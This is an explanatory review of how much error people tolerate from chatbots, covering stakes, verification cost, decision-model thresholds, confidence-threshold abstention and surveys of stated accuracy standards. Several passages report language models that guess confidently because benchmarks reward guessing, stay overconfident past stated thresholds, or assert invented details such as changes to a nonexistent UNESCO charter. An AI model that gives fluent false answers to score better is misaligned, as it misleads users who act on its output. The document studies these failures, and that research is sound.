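# How much error people tolerate from language models, and how that affects whether they use them

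## What it means to tolerate errors from a chatbot

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people use one by typing questions and requests. Most of its answers are useful and some are wrong. A person's *error tolerance* is the highest error rate at which that person will still use the tool for a given task. It varies from person to person, and from task to task for the same person.

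Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in twenty wrong. Someone planning a meal asks it what to use in place of buttermilk and cooks with whatever it suggests. If the answer is bad, the pancakes are flat, and the cook finds out within the hour. A student asks the same chatbot to summarise a research paper. Reading the paper would expose any mistake, but that is the work the student hoped to avoid, so the student checks two or three claims and accepts the rest. A lawyer asks for cases to support an argument in a brief that the lawyer will sign. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted precedents invented by an AI system. The lawyer in the example checks every case or does not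 use the chatbot.

The error rate is the same for all three, so other factors must explain what they do. *Stakes* are what someone loses by acting on a wrong answer. *Verification effort* is the time, money or expertise needed to check an answer. *Accountability* means having to justify a result to others and bear the consequences if it is wrong. The cook risks little. The student would need almost as much effort to check the answer as to do the work unaided. The lawyer can look up a case in minutes but is accountable for it in court.

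Tolerance also depends on how a person uses the answers. *Unchecked use* means acting on an answer without verifying it. *Checked use* means verifying an answer before using it, and redoing the work if it is wrong. A lawyer who verifies every citation can tolerate a much higher error rate than one who verifies none, because a caught error takes some time to fix, while an uncaught one may lead to a sanction. Decision models turn this comparison into a formula for the tolerance threshold.

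In February 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, a reader asked the computer scientist Ehud Reiter whether people would accept some errors in its texts. Reiter replied in *How accurate do chatGPT texts need to be?* that it depends on what the text is for, whether someone checks and edits it, and what kind of error it contains, and that none of this was new. A false statement can be acceptable in a draft cover letter, but not in a medical note if it concerns the patient's symptoms.

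### Why the errors are fluent and hard to spot

A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to two stages of model development. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word. Models learn grammar and spelling well because their patterns recur throughout the training text. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never has no basis for inferring it. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the training text contains no errors.

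Later training reduces these errors, but developers usually compare models by the share of questions they answer correctly. On that measure, "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer, so a model scores better by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Of two OpenAI models, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it gave wrong answers more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

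Researchers disagree about how much hallucination better training could eliminate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucination as a problem of incentives, which developers could change by rewarding models for abstaining. The disagreement depends largely on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

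When a model withholds answers it is unsure of, users lose some correct answers along with the wrong ones. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a tool or its user is and how often the answer is right. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell which quarter of the answers to distrust. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are wrong, and identifies discrimination as the weakness of current models. It estimates that a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also have to discard more than half of its correct answers.

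A chatbot's errors reach the user mixed in with correct answers, in the same confident prose. Wrong answers can even be more persuasive than correct ones. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a chatbot's answer without sources or explanation agreed with wrong answers 78.2% of the time and with correct ones 67.2%. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so this pattern probably would not hold for ordinary questions.

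### What counts as an error

An error rate of "one in twenty" also needs a unit. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy is the share of right answers. But a reply to an open-ended request may contain thirty claims, one of them false and several too vague to judge. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and avoid it by analysing errors in the abstract, which a user checking a real document cannot do. A summary may omit the one finding that mattered even if every sentence is true, while a clumsy draft letter may still save its author an hour. The student might forgive the clumsy prose but not the omission.

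Even when an error is easy to define, how it is counted can reverse a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that do not exist. As a share of all packages named, the rate ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. As a share of all responses, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, 2.15%, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests. Programmers who mind refusals would therefore choose a different model from those who mind false names.

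Error rates also vary widely between models on the same task. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on the names of 200 invented microbial species and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". The share of replies that treated an invented species as real ranged from 0.5% to 92%. No single error rate applies to chatbots in general, so how much error a person has to tolerate depends on the model and the task.

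### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude towards a tool, and *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on its output. The distinction goes back to Lee and See's work on automation. One can change without the other. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty significantly affect how much people rely on an AI system but not how much they trust it.

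*Overreliance* means accepting output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting output that is right. *Appropriate reliance* means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that try to measure it. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will perform well, but Raees and Papangelis classify this as compliance rather than appropriate reliance. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect.

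These terms apply to single answers, while error tolerance concerns a policy for a whole task. The cook who checks nothing overrelies on one answer in twenty. That may still be sensible, since checking all twenty would be more trouble than one flat batch of pancakes. A count of overreliance alone is therefore not enough to conclude that someone tolerates too much error.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. Experiments have tested this by letting people watch an algorithm make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* is the tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveyed the experimental evidence and concluded that people show neither tendency consistently and that both depend on context. He also warned against treating every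 refusal as irrational, since some people object on principle to handing a decision to a machine, however well it performs.

### Four explanations of apparent tolerance

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of these, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust in it. At least four different states of mind would lead people to keep using ChatGPT, so this result does not necessarily show that they tolerate its errors.

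Some people tolerate errors in the strict sense, meaning that they know the chatbot makes mistakes and accept them. One participant told Ryser and colleagues, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. A quarter of the participants said they decided whether to verify an answer based on the likely consequences of an error.

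Others underestimate the error rate. One participant who did not check ChatGPT's answers wrote, "I thought ChatGPT was reputable". Another first became uneasy on seeing the survey's example of a hallucination, and reported that every answer AI had ever given now felt insecure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in a model's answers generally matched the accuracy of those answers less well than the model's own confidence did. Such users may have a very low tolerance for errors but not yet know that the tool's error rate exceeds it.

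A person can also know roughly how often a chatbot makes errors and still fail to notice them. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) reports that some scientists who write code with AI overestimate the tool, while others know it is error-prone but overestimate their own ability to catch its errors. Knowing the subject makes a large difference. One participant interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) recognised incorrect points in subjects they were already researching, while another went by whether a sentence had "weird" wording. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends partly on expertise, and people who ask about unfamiliar subjects have the least of it.

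Research experience doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors either. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) gave three academic evaluators chatbot answers to trick questions, including one about changes to a UNESCO charter that does not exist. Google's Gemini correctly stated that there was no such charter, then listed changes to it anyway. None of the evaluators flagged the list, though their task in that round was to report errors. Three evaluators are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the case shows that an error can get past people who are looking for errors.

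The last explanation is that people lack a better alternative. Raees and Papangelis observe that people may have to rely on a system they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found this pattern among students, who trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. Social barriers kept them from asking the experts, so the experts were not a real alternative.

Usage figures alone can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to change something and see how users respond. If users learn the true error rate, those who had underestimated it should use the chatbot less, while those who had accepted it should continue as before. If the researcher marks the wrong answers, people who had overlooked them should react. Students who use a chatbot because they have no one to ask should stop using it once an approachable tutor is available.

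### What adoption can mean

"Adoption" also has several meanings. It can mean having tried a tool, using it regularly, using it for a particular task, or using its output unchecked. The 2024 European survey behind *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) asks workers a yes-or-no question about whether they use AI at work, which doesn't measure how often or how deeply they use it. *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (2026) asked 443 designers about each of four phases of their work. It counted 79.7% as adopters because they used AI in at least one phase, but only 35.1% of adopters used it in all four. Six people answered yes to a general question about AI use but then confirmed no use in any phase.

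Only the last sense, unchecked use, depends directly on tolerating errors in the answers people act on. A lawyer who consults a chatbot every day but verifies every line uses it heavily while tolerating almost no errors in the finished brief. Estimates of unchecked use vary with how the survey question is worded. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. In their own survey, 11% said they never verify, 51% said they verify selectively and 38% said they always verify. An employee who sometimes skips the check could be counted in both the 66% and the 51%.

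### What each kind of evidence can show

*Stated tolerance* is how much error people say they would accept, and *revealed tolerance* is how much their behaviour shows they accept. Surveys reach many people but mainly measure stated tolerance, which may not match behaviour. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants claimed to verify everything but also admitted to accepting summaries unchecked. Experiments can isolate causes because the researcher controls the error rate, the stakes and the information people receive. Irlenbusch cautions, however, that laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary life, and that field experiments may reflect the particular organisation or task. Interviews can uncover people's reasons, including the lack of an alternative, but they cover few people and rely on fallible memory. Records of use show what many people do but not why. Biswas and Lin examined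 489,283 chatbot exchanges and found that, where users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed the answer. Some of the users who sent the other 71.3% may have checked in another browser tab, which the logs do not record. Workplace records can also mislead because employees who know that their employer counts AI use may open the tool and ignore its output, which *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) calls "invocations without reliance".

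## When an imperfect answer is worth using: decision models

Someone who could use a chatbot for a task can act on its answer unchecked, check the answer first, or do the task by hand. A decision model adds up the effort and expected loss for each option to find which has the lowest total at a given error rate. The simplest version needs four quantities: the chance *p* that an answer is wrong, the loss *L* from acting on a wrong answer, the effort *v* of checking an answer, and the effort *c* of doing the task by hand.

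### A rule with three options

Unchecked use costs *L* when the answer is wrong and nothing when it is right, so its average cost is *pL*. Checked use costs *v* every time, plus *c* whenever the check turns up an error and the person has to redo the work. Its average cost is *v* + *pc*. Working without the chatbot costs *c* whatever the error rate. Comparing the options two at a time gives three thresholds:

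- Checked use beats no use when *p* is below 1 − *v*/*c*.
- Unchecked use beats checked use when *p* is below *v*/(*L* − *c*), provided that *L* is larger than *c*.
- Unchecked use beats no use when *p* is below *c*/*L*.

In this illustrative rule, the first threshold does not include the loss *L*. If a check catches every error, wrong answers do no damage, and the decision depends only on how long checking takes compared with doing the work.

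For the lawyer who needs cases for a brief, finding them by hand takes 60 minutes, so *c* is 60. Looking up the chatbot's cases takes 10 minutes. If a false case reaches the court, the lawyer loses time and income equivalent to 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. The first row of the table below shows which option has the lowest total in minutes at each error rate, and the other rows change one or two of the numbers.

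| Loss from an error (*L*) | Cost of a check (*v*) | Unchecked use is cheapest | Checked use is cheapest | No use is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10 | below 0.17% | 0.17% to 83% | above 83% |
| 6,000 | 50 | below 0.84% | 0.84% to 17% | above 17% |
| 120 | 50 | below 50% | never | above 50% |
| 6,000 | 10, but the check misses one error in ten | below 0.19% | 0.19% to 7.6% | above 7.6% |

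The lawyer in the first row should act on unchecked answers only if fewer than about one in 600 is wrong, but should keep using the chatbot, with checks, until five in six are wrong. The second limit is almost 500 times the first. The answer to "how accurate would a chatbot have to be for you to use it?" therefore depends on whether the person plans to check its answers.

The 83% limit is generous because the rule leaves out annoyance and the time spent typing the question. At an 80% error rate, checked use takes 10 minutes plus an average of 48 minutes of rework, which saves only two minutes compared with working by hand. A lawyer would probably give up well before having to throw away four out of five lists of cases.

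When a check takes 50 minutes, the limit for checked use falls from 83% to 17%. This is roughly the position of the student who wants a paper summarised. If an error would also lose only 120 minutes, checking is never the best option. It is better to use the answer unchecked if the error rate is below 50%, and to do the work by hand if it is higher. In general, checking is worth considering only if *v* is below *c*(1 − *c*/*L*), which is 30 minutes when *L* is 120 and just over 59 minutes when *L* is 6,000. When a wrong answer sets the user back less than doing the task by hand would, as may be true for the cook with the flat pancakes, unchecked use is best at any error rate.

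### Checks that miss errors

Suppose a check catches only a share *d* of errors, rather than all of them as assumed so far. Each error it catches costs *c* in rework, and each one it misses costs the full *L*, so checked use costs *v* + *p*(*dc* + (1 − *d*)*L*). Checked use costs less than no use when *p* is below (*c* − *v*)/(*dc* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

If the lawyer's ten-minute check catches 90% of errors, the limit drops from 83% to about 7.6%. Even if it catches 99%, the limit drops to 42%. The stakes didn't affect checked use when checks were perfect, but now they matter most, because one missed error is as bad as a hundred rounds of rework. People who overrate their ability to spot errors will therefore use a chatbot for high-stakes work when they would do better to work without it or check its output more thoroughly. A catch rate well below 100% is plausible, since all three academic evaluators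 missed the invented changes to the UNESCO charter.

### Accountability, alternatives and human error

Accountability raises *L*. Suppose that an analyst asks a chatbot for a summary that takes 50 minutes to check and an hour to write by hand. An error loses the analyst 120 minutes if the summary is for their own notes, but 6,000 if they sign it and send it to a client. If the error rate is 10%, the analyst should use the summary unchecked for notes but check it before sending it to a client. If the error rate is 30%, the analyst should still use it unchecked for notes but write the client's summary by hand. So accountability can change how much people check AI output without changing how much they use it, and a survey of whether people use AI would not detect that effect.

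Lacking an alternative raises *c*. For someone who can't do the task, *c* is the time and money needed to find and pay a person who can, or the loss from going without. If *c* is 600 minutes instead of 60 and the person can't check the answer, the limit for unchecked use at *L* = 6,000 rises from 1% to 10%. A student with nobody to ask may therefore be right to accept ten times as many errors as a student with a tutor.

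Human work contains errors too. If a person doing the task by hand makes an undetected error with probability *e*, working without the chatbot costs *c* + *eL*, and using the chatbot unchecked costs less when *p* is below *e* + *c*/*L*. If those are the only two options, a lawyer who gets 2% of such tasks wrong should accept an error rate of up to 3% from an unchecked chatbot. Someone who compares the chatbot with flawless human work will set the limit too low, which is one way algorithm aversion could arise.

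### The same calculation for an organisation

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models checked use across a whole workplace, using the example of a security operations centre, where analysts go through alerts about possible cyberattacks. When the language model's answer is right, the analyst finishes in a fraction of the usual time, even counting the time spent writing the prompt and checking the output. When it is wrong, the analyst redoes the whole task and loses some extra time. If that extra time equals the time spent on prompting and checking, the labour cost reduces to *v* + *pc*, as in the rule above. The paper then adds the price of running the language model and the one-off cost of training staff and changing procedures.

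The salary figures came from US labour statistics. No benchmark exists for the effort each alert needs, so those estimates came from the researchers' own experience and the judgement of senior practitioners. The imagined centre receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which about 208 need an analyst. The analysis covered six kinds of language model, with 10,000 random draws for each configuration to reflect uncertainty about the inputs. Most configurations lost money. Only accurate models bought through a cloud service made a profit, and only when set-up costs and uncertainty were both low.

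The simulation also shows that the time people spend on every answer, right or wrong, matters more than the extra time they lose on wrong ones. With the most accurate models and low uncertainty, adoption could pay back set-up costs of about 10% of the centre's normal operating costs. Removing the extra time lost on wrong answers raised that figure to 20%, while letting the language model work with full autonomy raised it to 80–90%.

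For this finding, Casoria and colleagues assume that analysts detect and redo every wrong answer. They give a formula for how many errors analysts could miss before adoption loses money, which is the saving left after set-up costs divided by the cost of one missed error, but their simulations set the number of missed errors to zero. Zero is hard to believe for a fully autonomous system, where the profit is largest, because no analyst reads each answer.

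### Knowing where a tool fails

The three-option rule uses one value of *p* for the whole task. But a chatbot may answer one question correctly and get a very similar one wrong, and its users seldom know in advance which answer will be wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats the decision to adopt such a tool as an information problem. Users see the tool's average quality but need to know how reliable it is on their particular task.

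Gans pictures tasks as points along a line, with similar tasks close together. The tool knows the right answer at points scattered at random along the line, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between two known points it estimates the answer from its neighbours. The expected squared error of the estimate, σ², is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. A user who relies on the tool for a task receives

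1 − σ²/*q*,

and a user who does without it receives 0. The parameter *q* is the amount of error at which the user breaks even. It is high when stakes are low or checking is easy, and low when stakes are high or checking is costly. It is thus a formal counterpart of error tolerance, though it limits the size of an error where the three-option rule limits the share of wrong answers.

A "blind" user has to decide whether to rely on the tool without knowing where in a gap each task falls. The average gap between known points is 1/λ long. Tasks, however, land in long gaps more often than in short ones, simply because long gaps take up more of the line, and the gap around a randomly chosen task turns out to be 2/λ long on average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Within a gap of length *X* the average squared error is *X*/6, so the blind user should expect an error of 1/(3λ) and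 should adopt the tool only if

*q* ≥ 1/(3λ).

Anyone who worked from the typical gap would expect an error of 1/(6λ), half the true figure, and would adopt too readily.

Gans illustrates the paradox with a bridge resting on pylons, which stand for the known points. Its spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which sags. An engineer averaging the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who will accept an average of up to 6 metres is right to stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's average is within that limit. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker will now cross, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. Similarly, a better language model makes fewer errors overall, but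 its failures remain just as unevenly spread.

A user who knows σ² for each task can use the tool where σ² is low and avoid it where σ² is high, which makes the tool useful without any improvement to it. Gans proves that such a user always gets some value from the tool, however low its average quality. When *q* is 1/(3λ), using the tool for every task is worth nothing on average, but selective use is worth about a third of what a perfect tool would be worth. When *q* is half that, using it for every task loses as much as a perfect tool would gain, while selective use is still worth about 18% of a perfect tool's value.

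The same thing happens in the three-option rule. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, acting on a wrong answer loses 1,200 minutes, and answers can't be checked. Using a chatbot then saves time only if its error rate is below 5%. One chatbot is wrong 6% of the time on every kind of question, which loses 72 minutes per task on average, so nobody should use it. Another is wrong 10% of the time overall, with an error rate of 1% on half of the questions and 19% on the other half. A user who can't tell the halves apart should reject it too. A user who can will use it for the easy half, losing an average of 12 minutes per task, and do the hard half by hand. This user averages 36 minutes per task overall, so the less accurate chatbot is the better tool for them.

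Two colleagues may face the same error rate, with the same stakes and the same tolerance for error, yet only one adopts the chatbot, because that person has learned which requests it handles well. Gans argues that such learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways, because experience with one request reveals little about the next. Developers can speed it up by having the tool indicate how uncertain its answers are. Below the adoption threshold, people who don't know which requests the tool handles well don't use it. A somewhat better language model doesn't help them if it is still below the threshold, but an uncertainty signal is useful immediately. Above the threshold, such signals matter less because using the tool without this knowledge is already worthwhile.

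Gans chose these assumptions to make the mathematics tractable, and he does not fit the model to data on users. The evidence he cites for uneven performance includes a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. This evidence supports the premise that performance is uneven, but not the model's threshold. Because the single parameter *q* combines the stakes with the effort of checking, the model also can't be used to distinguish a person who refuses a chatbot because errors would be ruinous from one who refuses because checking takes too long, though the remedies are different.

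### Telling the chatbot how much error is acceptable

A chatbot could do some of this sorting itself by declining questions it would probably get wrong. How sure it should be before answering depends on the user. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test questions instruct the language model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

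The penalty makes *t* the break-even point. If the language model's chance of being right is *r*, answering earns on average

*r* − (1 − *r*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *r* is greater than *t*. A 50% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points. (The 2025 text prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which does not fit its own formula, and the 2026 version has 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have long worked this way, among them India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, which took off marks for wrong answers and told candidates so.

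The threshold depends on the same quantities as before. For a user who will not check, a correct answer saves *c*, and a wrong one leaves them *L* − *c* worse off than doing the work by hand. The penalty for a wrong answer should therefore be (*L* − *c*)/*c*, which gives a threshold of 1 − *c*/*L*. If the work takes an hour by hand, a user who would lose 120 minutes to a wrong answer wants answers that are at least 50% likely to be right, and a user who would lose 6,000 minutes wants at least 99%. Kalai and colleagues point out that no single language model can suit everyone if the threshold is not stated, unless the model is always correct.

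A language model that isn't given a confidence threshold for answering applies its own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions with the option of abstaining, but no threshold. GPT-4o became more likely to answer than to abstain at a confidence of about 77%. By the formula above, this means treating a wrong answer as a little more than three times as bad as a right answer is good. That threshold is too high for someone who stands to lose 120 minutes and much too low for someone who stands to lose 6,000.

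Stating a threshold helps only if language models can follow it. In the 2026 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on short factual questions. All four abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but they remained too confident. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A user with high stakes who relied on a stated threshold would still get more wrong answers than the threshold allowed.

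Developers can also train a language model for this purpose. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the trained model hallucinated equally often whatever target the prompt contained. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to the way training rescales scores. The procedure generates several answers to one question, scores them, and rescales the scores to a common spread. Most groups of answers contain only one or two different scores, and rescaling two scores erases the difference between a small penalty and a large one. The model therefore never learned that errors carried a larger penalty under a 90% target than under a 50% target. He, He and colleagues solved the problem by leaving out the rescaling and keeping the largest penalties from outweighing the rest.

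As the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, a small model trained this way went from declining about 19% of questions to declining about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to about 81%, nine points short of the 90% target. A larger model came very close to its targets when He and colleagues pooled all the test questions. But on a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, and a model that got every answer wrong would have fallen short by only 45. On competition mathematics, the small model at first withheld mostly wrong answers and kept nearly all of its correct ones. A stated threshold therefore works tolerably when the language model can judge its own reasoning but badly when it lacks the facts, and users are least likely to notice the problem when the facts are missing.

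Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely put a confidence threshold in a request. A user would have to estimate *c* and *L* to choose a sensible one.

### When checking costs too much

In the three-option rule, a rise in the cost of checking makes checked use less attractive, but it doesn't determine what replaces it. Once checking is too expensive to consider, people should use answers unchecked if *p* is below *c*/*L* and stop using the chatbot if it is above. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect unchecked use to win. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

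Their argument starts from two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and on how long people must wait to see whether a decision worked out. They divide work into four zones according to whether it is cheap to automate and whether people can afford to verify it:

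| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first popular uses of generative AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. As AI systems take on longer tasks with higher stakes, more work moves into the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition will push firms to deploy AI there anyway, and that doing so becomes "privately rational".

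The argument depends largely on the word "privately", as the worked example can show. Suppose that an error wastes 6,000 minutes in all, but the firm that makes it loses only 120 and its customers lose the rest. A check takes 50 minutes. The firm minimises its own lost time by using answers unchecked at any error rate up to 50%. If it had to bear the whole loss, it would use answers unchecked only below 0.84%, check them up to 17%, and do the work by hand above that. At an error rate of 30%, then, the firm saves time by adopting the tool, but the firm and its customers together lose far more time than the tool saves. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that return the loss to the firm.

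They also doubt that a second AI system can do the checking, because it may miss the same errors as the first. If such a check took the lawyer one minute instead of ten but missed one error in ten, the highest error rate at which checked use is worthwhile would be about 9%, compared with 83% for the slower check that catches every error.

The same rise in checking costs leads a lawyer who bears the whole loss to use a language model less, except at the lowest error rates. The prediction of Catalini and colleagues, which they derive from a model, thus holds where firms or employees can pass losses on, or where errors are rare enough. As indirect evidence, they cite the management scholar Ethan Mollick's accounts of employees who secretly use AI to produce more, while their managers' performance measures seldom track whether anyone checked the output. These accounts are evidence of hidden use,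 but the employees may still have checked their work. Measured review times, such as those for financial documents, would test the prediction more directly.

### When users have to guess the error rate

The three-option rule assumes that people know *p*. Most don't, and underestimating it can do much more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the lawyer with a ten-minute check and 6,000 minutes at stake believes the error rate is 0.1% when it is really 5%. The lawyer skips the checks and loses an average of 300 minutes per task, instead of 13 with checking. If the lawyer believes the rate is 5% when it is really 0.1%, the lawyer checks needlessly and loses about 10 minutes instead of 6. When stakes are high and checks are quick, a person who is unsure of the error rate does well to assume the higher figure. Seemingly exaggerated distrust of a chatbot may therefore be a reasonable response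 to not knowing how good it is.

*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates users who read lists of answers, some written by people and some by ChatGPT, and accept, verify or discard each one. They start with no firm opinion about how often each kind of source is wrong and learn this from experience. They also weigh the stakes, which are scored from 0 to 1. Zerhoudi takes the scores from published surveys on trust in AI, with medicine at 0.95 and casual explanations at 0.20. Each check uses up some of their limited effort, which partly recovers between sessions. When they have too little left for a check, they accept an answer they would have preferred to verify.

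The simulated users verified 34.5% of answers with this budget and 70.2% without it. The budget also raised the simulation's measure of regret over bad decisions by about four percentage points. Fatigue can therefore halve how often someone checks, even when the stakes and their tolerance for error stay the same. In the three-option rule, this means that *v* is higher for the tenth answer of the afternoon than for the first.

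Zerhoudi's numbers come from a simulation rather than from observing people, and they depend on the effort budget it assumes. A different budget would have produced a different share of verified answers. Decision models in general work out what a person should do to keep average costs down, which is not necessarily what people do. Someone who fears a single ruinous error more than many small delays will behave as if *L* were larger than it is. Someone who enjoys the work may treat *c* as close to zero. Experiments have also found departures from the models that adjusting the costs does not easily explain. Researchers can still test the rule. If people respond to costs as it assumes, faster checking should lead them to check more and to keep using tools that make more errors, even if their trust in those tools stays the same.

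## Surveys of the accuracy people say they require

The most direct way to learn how much error people will tolerate is to ask them how many wrong results in 100 they would accept. Their answers can be compared with the thresholds in the decision models. Researchers have asked this question mainly about medical AI and algorithms that score people. Surveys about chatbots and other everyday AI tools have mostly asked how important accuracy is, or how often people think the tools are wrong.

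### Accuracy at work and in personal life

Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, surveyed 300 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia in September 2024. Respondents rated how important accurate results were from the AI-powered tools they used for work, and then from those they used in their personal lives, on a scale from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"). Only 170 people answered both questions.

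Of those 170, 24.1% called accuracy extremely important at work, against 8.8% in personal life. The shares who called it either "very important" or "extremely important" were 67.0% for work and 32.9% for personal life. The average rating was 3.86 for work and 3.08 for personal life. The top rating was given by 29 people for work but not for personal life, and by 3 people for personal life but not for work.

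The abstract mistakenly reports a *z*-value of 6.29 for the gap between 24.1% and 8.8%. That value belongs to the broader measure, and the paper's table gives 3.80 for the narrower one. A *z*-value measures how far a difference exceeds what chance would produce, and values above about 2 conventionally count as significant, so the gap is significant with either value.

The three-option rule would predict this direction, because mistakes at work tend to have worse consequences and someone has to answer for them. But the ratings don't measure how much error respondents would accept. A lawyer who checks every citation could call accuracy "extremely important" and still have good reason to use a chatbot that is wrong half the time. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "accurate" meant. Besanson and Todeschini define it as reliability within a tolerance that depends on the stakes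 and on what it takes to correct an error, but they acknowledge that respondents never saw this definition. The categories are also broad, since "work" includes both surgery and drafting an internal memo, and "personal life" ranges from playlists to questions about symptoms.

In the survey, 43% of respondents lack a complete pair of answers to the work and personal questions. The paper reports that 14.0% of answers were missing for the work question and 14.3% for the personal one, which together could remove at most 28% of the sample. The paper does not explain the difference.

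Besanson and Todeschini also looked for traits that predict who is stricter about accuracy at work than in personal life. The strongest positive predictor was rating accuracy extremely important at work, but this nearly restates the outcome. Of the 41 people who gave that rating, all were stricter at work except the 12 who gave the same rating for personal life. The abstract also links stricter work standards to heavy app use and experience, but in the regression table neither the number of apps nor experience has an effect distinguishable from zero.

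People who relied more on AI at work were clearly less likely to be stricter about accuracy at work than at home, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A one-unit rise in reliance cut the odds to about an eighth (coefficient −2.03). Besanson and Todeschini suggest that heavy users may be comfortable with occasional errors, which would make tolerance a cause of adoption. But their outcome only compares the two ratings, so it doesn't show how high either one is. Someone who rates accuracy 3 at work and 2 at home counts as stricter at work, while someone who rates it 4 in both settings doesn't. Heavy users may therefore have high standards in both settings, or they may have learned which tasks the tool handles well and so worry less about its accuracy at work. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

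In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,503 US adults how often generative AI makes mistakes (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). Seventy per cent answered "sometimes", "often" or "very often". Users and non-users gave similar answers, so believing that AI makes mistakes does not by itself explain who avoids it. The scale is rough, however, because "sometimes" may mean one answer in five to one person and one in a hundred to another.

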